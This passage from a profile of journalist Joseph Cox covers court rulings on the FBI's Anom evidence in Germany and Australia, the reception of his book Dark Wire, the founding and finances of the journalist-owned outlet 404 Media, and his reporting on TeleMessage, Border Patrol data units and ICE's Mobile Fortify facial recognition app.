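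Cox's main concern is that the public had no say. He told Darknet Diaries that the FBI set out "to wire-tap the world" and could do so because the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches in the United States, does not protect people abroad. The Justice Department would not approve the same monitoring of phones at home. Police forces also hid the source of their information, sometimes by attributing it to an informant in their reports. This kept Anom secret but made the evidence harder for defendants to challenge.

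Cox describes himself as generally in favour of privacy and says that the FBI "facilitated crime" by running Anom, but he does not call the operation wrong. He thinks that the people involved took their ethical responsibilities seriously, and allows that the public might accept the trade-offs if it knew about them. He expects more operations of this kind. An agent at the Vancouver conference was looking forward to the next version, and Dutch authorities told Cox they were already doing similar work.

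### What the courts decided

Defendants in several countries have tried to exclude the messages from their trials. In San Diego, defence lawyers asked a judge to make the government name the third country, as Cox reported in Vice's *Defense Lawyers Push Judge to Reveal Secret Country*. They argued that they could not check whether the evidence was lawful without knowing where it came from.

German courts disagreed about the same problem. In 2023 a court in Memmingen acquitted a defendant because no one could verify how the authorities had obtained the chats, according to the ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2023), Bavaria's legal database. Higher courts in Frankfurt and Saarbrücken had allowed the evidence. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) settled the main question on 9 January 2025, ruling in *Verwertbarkeit amerikanischer Anom-Daten zur Aufklärung schwerer Straftaten* (2025) that courts could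 use Anom data to prosecute serious crimes. On 23 September the Federal Constitutional Court found no constitutional objection to a conviction that relied heavily on the messages.

Both courts assumed that the unnamed country had followed the law, since they had seen no facts to the contrary. But six days after the second decision, the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung reported that the Vilnius judge had approved copying "a server" without being told that Lithuanian police had rented it for the FBI. The request also did not mention the FBI's role in creating Anom or that the surveillance would be continuous.

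The German lawyers Althaus and Samek (2025), in *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat*, argue that the courts set an impossible test. A defendant had to show that something had gone wrong in Lithuania, but could not see the court order or even learn which country had issued it. Their objection to the two rulings is persuasive, but it is less clear who misled the judge. They blame both the FBI and the Lithuanian authorities, but leaked correspondence described by LRT suggests that the FBI's first draft disclosed its control of the server, and that Lithuanian officials proposed removing that disclosure.

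On 11 February 2026, the BGH (2026) overturned the acquittals of three men on some drug charges. A court in Fulda had acquitted them because it could not check the Anom evidence. The defence now argued that police and prosecutors had deceived the Lithuanian judges, but the BGH said it could not investigate a new factual claim on appeal and left it to the court that would hold the new trial.

In Australia, parliament intervened before the High Court could rule. Two defendants in South Australia, known as CD and TB, argued that the police had illegally intercepted their messages. They lost at trial and in the state's Court of Appeal, but on 7 November 2024 the High Court agreed to hear the case. The government introduced a bill a fortnight later, according to AUSPUBLAW's *AN0M in the High Court*, and both houses had passed it by 28 November. The *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application)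 Act 2024* declared that the police had obtained the evidence lawfully, and the declaration also applied retrospectively.

CD and TB then challenged the new law, arguing that parliament was doing the work of a court. The High Court of Australia unanimously rejected this argument on 8 October 2025 in *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025). That left nothing to decide in the original appeal, so the court never ruled on whether the police had broken the law as it stood when they read the messages.

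### Reception

Kirkus Reviews called the book "fast-moving" and "exciting", and praised it as a vivid true-crime story despite its "geekery". It noted that the FBI had more data than it could easily analyse, but concluded that the operation worked. It said little about the legal questions. *Very Quick Review* (2026), on the blog Civilian Reader, also found the story engaging.

As the publisher, Hachette naturally quotes praise from The Wall Street Journal, which compared the book to a good crime thriller, and The Economist. It also quotes the Financial Times, which asked whether the police went too far. The journalist Julia Angwin, who has written a book on surveillance, said that *Dark Wire* "truly terrified" her. Cox's interviewer at Semafor instead came away thinking that the police were good at their jobs and that surveillance was good. Cox said he expected readers to split in this way.

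Hachette also lists *Dark Wire* as one of the best books of 2024 in both The Economist and the Financial Times.

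## Founding 404 Media and reporting there

Cox joined Vice as an intern in 2013 and worked there on and off for ten years. On the day 404 Media launched, he confirmed in Hell Gate's *Ctrl + Alt + Delete* that he had left Vice as a senior staff writer. He had owned a quarter of 404 Media for more than nine months when *Dark Wire* came out in June 2024.

### Leaving Vice

Vice Media, once valued at $5.7 billion according to TheWrap, filed for bankruptcy in May 2023. A group of its lenders, led by Fortress Investment Group, bought the company, and the sale closed about three weeks before 404 Media launched on 22 August. The Daily Beast's *Ex-Vice Staffers Launch New Tech Outlet Weeks After Bankruptcy Sale* reported that Vice laid off staff during those months and left freelancers unpaid. Vice's union said that scores of former employees were still waiting for their money.

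The bankruptcy filings also disclosed what Vice's executives earned, including large bonuses. Cox told Hell Gate that this made him decide to leave: "OK, this is untenable. I'm out." The figures looked worse to Maiberg, who had haggled over minimum salaries as a member of the union's bargaining committee. The four planned the new company on nights and weekends over a few months.

The founders say they quit Vice. In a first-anniversary post, 404 Media (2024) said that "the four of us quit our jobs", and 404 Media's *We Are Going to Be Okay* (2026) said that they "each put in our notice". They had reason to think Vice might lay them off if they stayed, and Cole told Study Hall's *Q&A With Samantha Cole, Co-Founder of 404 Media* that this worry was part of why they left. Some later summaries imply that Vice dismissed them. Newsjunkie, for example, wrote that Motherboard's staff "lost their jobs"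 after the bankruptcy.

### A company owned by four journalists

Each founder owns 25 per cent of the company, whose legal name is Dark Mode LLC. The founders call it journalist-owned, meaning that the reporters hold the shares and have no outside investor or parent company.

The writer of a one-person newsletter also owns the business, but has no partners to edit stories, keep the site going during a holiday or share legal bills. A start-up's investors can pay for a full newsroom at once, but they expect their money back with a profit. Koebler pointed out that nobody had offered them $100 million, but Maiberg told Hell Gate that he would rather grow slowly than accept that much from an investor who expected three times as much back within a year.

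Cole avoided the term "worker-owned" at the launch. The founders were the only workers then, but they had not decided whether future employees would get shares. Her caution was sensible, because the company now pays several people who aren't founders. Others do use the term, including the Columbia Journalism Review in *404 Media and the hopes of worker-owned journalism* (2024).

In its launch post, 404 Media blamed the failure of new media companies on investments at absurd valuations, the pursuit of growth regardless of the consequences, and above all overheads such as expensive offices, executive salaries and consultants, rather than a lack of readers or revenue. The founders proposed instead to "pay journalists to do journalism".

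### The money

The founders each put in about $1,000, which paid for the web address, email accounts and publishing software. They lived on their savings at first. A subscription cost $10 a month or $100 a year at launch. 404 Media still charged those prices in August 2026, and also offered a "Superfan" tier at $1,000 a year. Free members get a weekly round-up and some articles.

In February 2024, Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, published *Six months in, journalist-owned tech publication 404 Media is profitable* (Tameez, 2024). MediaPost noted in *404 Media Says It Is Profitable Six Months In* that the founders had each taken back their $1,000 but would not give figures.

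Calling the company profitable was a modest claim, since the main cost of a company like this is its owners' pay, which they set themselves. They met every month to see what they could afford, and everyone received the same amount. Two months after the announcement, Koebler told the Columbia Journalism Review that he had stopped "crushing my savings every month" and was getting close to covering his rent from the company's income.

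404 Media became more open about its subscriber numbers in autumn 2024. On *One Year Anniversary Subscriber Bonanza*, a podcast for subscribers recorded on 2 October 2024, Cox checked the number of paying subscribers and said it was 6,117. Koebler recalled 600 or 700 in the first two days and 1,000 within a week or two, then a slow autumn in 2023, when a Black Friday sale brought in only about 40. The company reached 2,000 around January 2024 and gained another 2,000 in the next month or two.

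If each of those 6,117 people paid $100 a year, subscriptions brought in about $610,000 before discounts and fees. Cox said that the vast majority of the company's income came from subscribers, and the rest from sources such as advertising. That income is enough to support four people but not a newsroom of Motherboard's size.

By August 2025 the founders were confident that the company would survive. On 404 Media's *Two Year Subscriber Bonanza* (2025), Koebler said that few subscribers were cancelling, but admitted that the founders did not really know how to calculate the rate. In August 2026 he wrote in *Behind the Blog* that the business was "extremely working". That November the founders were offering 25 per cent off annual subscriptions. *Support CYBER JOURNALISM With Our Cyber Monday Sale* (2026), which Cox wrote with the other three founders, still described the company as journalist-owned.

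### Doubts about the model

Margot Susca, who studies the economics of news at American University, told the Columbia Journalism Review that newsrooms have usually left the business side to other people for a reason. "The best journalists in the world may not know anything about running a company," she said. But she would still bet on one of these sites outlasting a news site owned by private equity.

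404 Media's overheads are low partly because the founders do the work other companies hire people for. According to its second-anniversary post, Maiberg answered customers' emails, Koebler mailed the merchandise, Cole organised events, and Cox managed the podcast, dealt with one of the advertising partners and fixed technical problems. Cox also hosts the podcast, and for a while he uploaded every episode to each platform himself. He gained about an hour a week when he wrote instructions so that the producer could do it, though he said it felt like much more.

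Koebler and Maiberg said in 2025 that their work-life balance was better than at Vice because they no longer had to deal with crises that executives had caused. Cox, however, said the company had never felt busier. He used to tie his identity closely to his work, which he called a route to burnout. He had stopped doing that, but he still felt he had to act at once when a source brought him something important about surveillance or ICE.

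Maiberg had imagined slowly rebuilding something like Motherboard, but the logistics and legal requirements of hiring were much more complicated than he expected. He and Koebler also found that they didn't want to go back to being editors. Instead, the company has mostly added part-time help and contributors. Becky Ferreira writes a Saturday science newsletter, Matthew Gault covers the military and AI, and Case Harts was running the social media accounts part-time in 2025. Evelyn Kwong is also a contributor, according to Talking Biz News' *Wired's Kwong joins 404 Media*. In August 2025 the four founders were still writing the vast majority of the articles.

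404 Media is good evidence that four experienced reporters can make a living without investors. It is weaker evidence that overheads sank companies like Vice, because it has avoided the problem by staying small. Koebler more or less conceded this when he said that a 40-person version, built with millions of somebody else's money, would be "fundamentally a totally different thing".

### Finding readers, and copies made with AI

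The founders called discoverability their biggest challenge in 2024. Social networks were sending them fewer readers, and other websites were using AI to copy their articles. *We Need Your Email Address* (Koebler, 2024), published that January, gave these as reasons for making readers register. Registration was free, but Koebler estimated that about 1,000 people decided to pay in the weeks around the announcement.

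Maiberg thought that Google ranked their articles lower once readers had to register to read them. They also had a complaint about Google News, and Cox had a new example on the day he read out the subscriber count. He had just reported that Harvard students had combined Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses with facial recognition, a language model and people-search sites to identify strangers in public. He had interviewed the students and checked that the system worked. When he searched Google News for the story, he found articles by The Verge and MacRumors that cited his, but his own did not appear.

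As Cox remembered it, Google News had listed AI-made copies of 404 Media's articles but not the originals. He called the copies "garbage" and said the principle angered him more than the lost traffic. He didn't want to depend on Google, and saw email as the best way to reach readers directly. Maiberg was calmer, because enough people were already finding the site through friends and other publications.

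Partnerships also help 404 Media. *Wired strikes partnership with 404 Media* (Roush, 2024) reports that on 4 November 2024 the technology magazine Wired agreed to co-publish two 404 Media articles a month. 404 Media stressed that it remained fully independent and was still managed by its four founders. The two newsrooms later began reporting some investigations together. Cox values a similar arrangement with the Capitol Forum, a publication for lawyers and regulators, mainly because it puts his stories about personal data in front of people who can act on them, though it also pays a little.

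### The Texas subpoena

404 Media faced a legal fight over one of Cox's articles. In June 2024 he reported on a leaked Google database that tracked six years of the company's potential privacy and security problems. That October the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, subpoenaed 404 Media for the database, Cox's unpublished drafts, and every document and message he had relied on or considered. Texas was suing Google under a state law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, and 404 Media was not a party to the case.

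404 Media had not published the database because it contained personal information about potentially thousands of Google's customers and employees. Koebler (2024) explained in *404 Media Objects to Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's Subpoena* that the company's lawyers objected to the subpoena on 6 December. They relied mainly on California's shield law, which protects journalists from having to hand over unpublished material or name their sources, and also on the state and federal constitutions. Koebler and his co-founders added that Paxton should get the database from Google. This was a strong practical point, because Texas was already suing Google and could demand the records from it.

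By August 2025 the company had fought off the subpoena. The founders said the fight was expensive and that subscribers had paid for it. Cole said neither the lawyer nor the insurance was cheap. These are also overheads that a company publishing leaked documents can't easily cut.

404 Media has also sued to get government documents. According to its *Announcements*, it sued US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to obtain the agency's $2 million contract with Paragon, which sells software for breaking into phones. 404 Media and the Freedom of the Press Foundation also sued the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, for an agreement that gave ICE the personal data of nearly 80 million patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. 404 Media published the agreement on 6 January 2026.

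### Cox's own reporting

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, gave 404 Media one of its awards in 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *404 Media*. Several of the outlet's best-known stories are by Cox's colleagues. Cole revealed that Nvidia had been copying YouTube videos to train AI, Koebler tracked AI-generated spam on Facebook, and Maiberg investigated a marketplace for AI pornography of real people.

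Cox kept reporting on the subjects he had covered at Motherboard. His launch-day article showed how personal data leaked from credit bureaus to criminals on Telegram, where a bot would find almost anyone in America for about $15. A year later he still thought it was one of his best articles for the site. In 2024 he reported on a service that produced realistic photos of fake identity documents in seconds. He tested it himself, as he had tested the cloned voice on the bank, and used one of the fakes to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

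In May 2025 Cox and the security journalist Micah Lee reported that a hacker had broken into TeleMessage, a company whose modified version of the messaging app Signal had customers in the Trump administration. The software kept copies of messages for organisations that have to archive them. Afgoo had given Anom's programmers the same reason for secretly copying messages, but TeleMessage's customers knew about the copies. Both systems had a similar weakness, because an intruder could steal the stored copies even if the original messages were encrypted.

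Customers learned of the hack from the article. Soon afterward, TeleMessage suspended its service, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) paused its use of the app, and lawmakers demanded answers from the Justice Department.

In September 2026 Cox reported that the Border Patrol had secretive units analysing Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass their findings to local police, who stop drivers the government thinks may be worth searching, even though nobody suspects them of a specific crime. In *border patrol*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, Cushing saw this as a way to seize more money and property from drivers.

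### Mobile Fortify

Cox's most important reporting on AI at 404 Media concerns Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that ICE officers carry on their phones. He revealed it on 26 June 2025 in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, using leaked internal emails. An officer points the phone's camera at someone's face or fingers, and the app tries to identify the person. To identify faces on the street, it uses a CBP system that normally photographs travellers as they enter or leave the country.

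One of the emails went to everyone in the ICE branch that carries out deportations. It told officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025). The project also lists a DHS privacy document on the app dated 1 February 2025, so the department had considered the app's effect on privacy almost five months before the public learned of the app through the leak Cox reported.

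In July Cox obtained the app's user manuals. In 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, he reported that the app combined records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, which he called an unprecedented linking of government databases. ICE could later add data from commercial sources, which would connect the app to the data trade he had investigated at Motherboard.

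Police in the United States already used facial recognition when Cox reported on Mobile Fortify. In a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Facial recognition app linked with government data* (2025), he explained how the app differs from Clearview AI, a better-known tool that searches photos collected from social media and the wider web. Clearview might give an officer a name and some social media accounts, whereas Mobile Fortify starts with the person's identity and retrieves records that only the government may have.

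DHS and the State Department did not answer Cox's questions for the July story, and the FBI referred him to ICE. He later collected videos of ICE and CBP officers scanning people in public. In one, an officer looks at his phone and then asks a boy to confirm his name.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, relayed the government's main defence of the app, Mobile Fortify. He told 404 Media that ICE considered a match definitive, and that an officer could trust it over a birth certificate. In January 2026 Cox published evidence against that position from testimony he had obtained. A CBP official had described scanning a woman's face during a raid in Oregon the previous year, and the app had returned two different names for her.

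At least one of those names must have been wrong, unless the woman had records under both. This single case undermines a rule that an officer may believe the app over a person's own documents, though it can't show how often the app makes mistakes. The account came from a government official.
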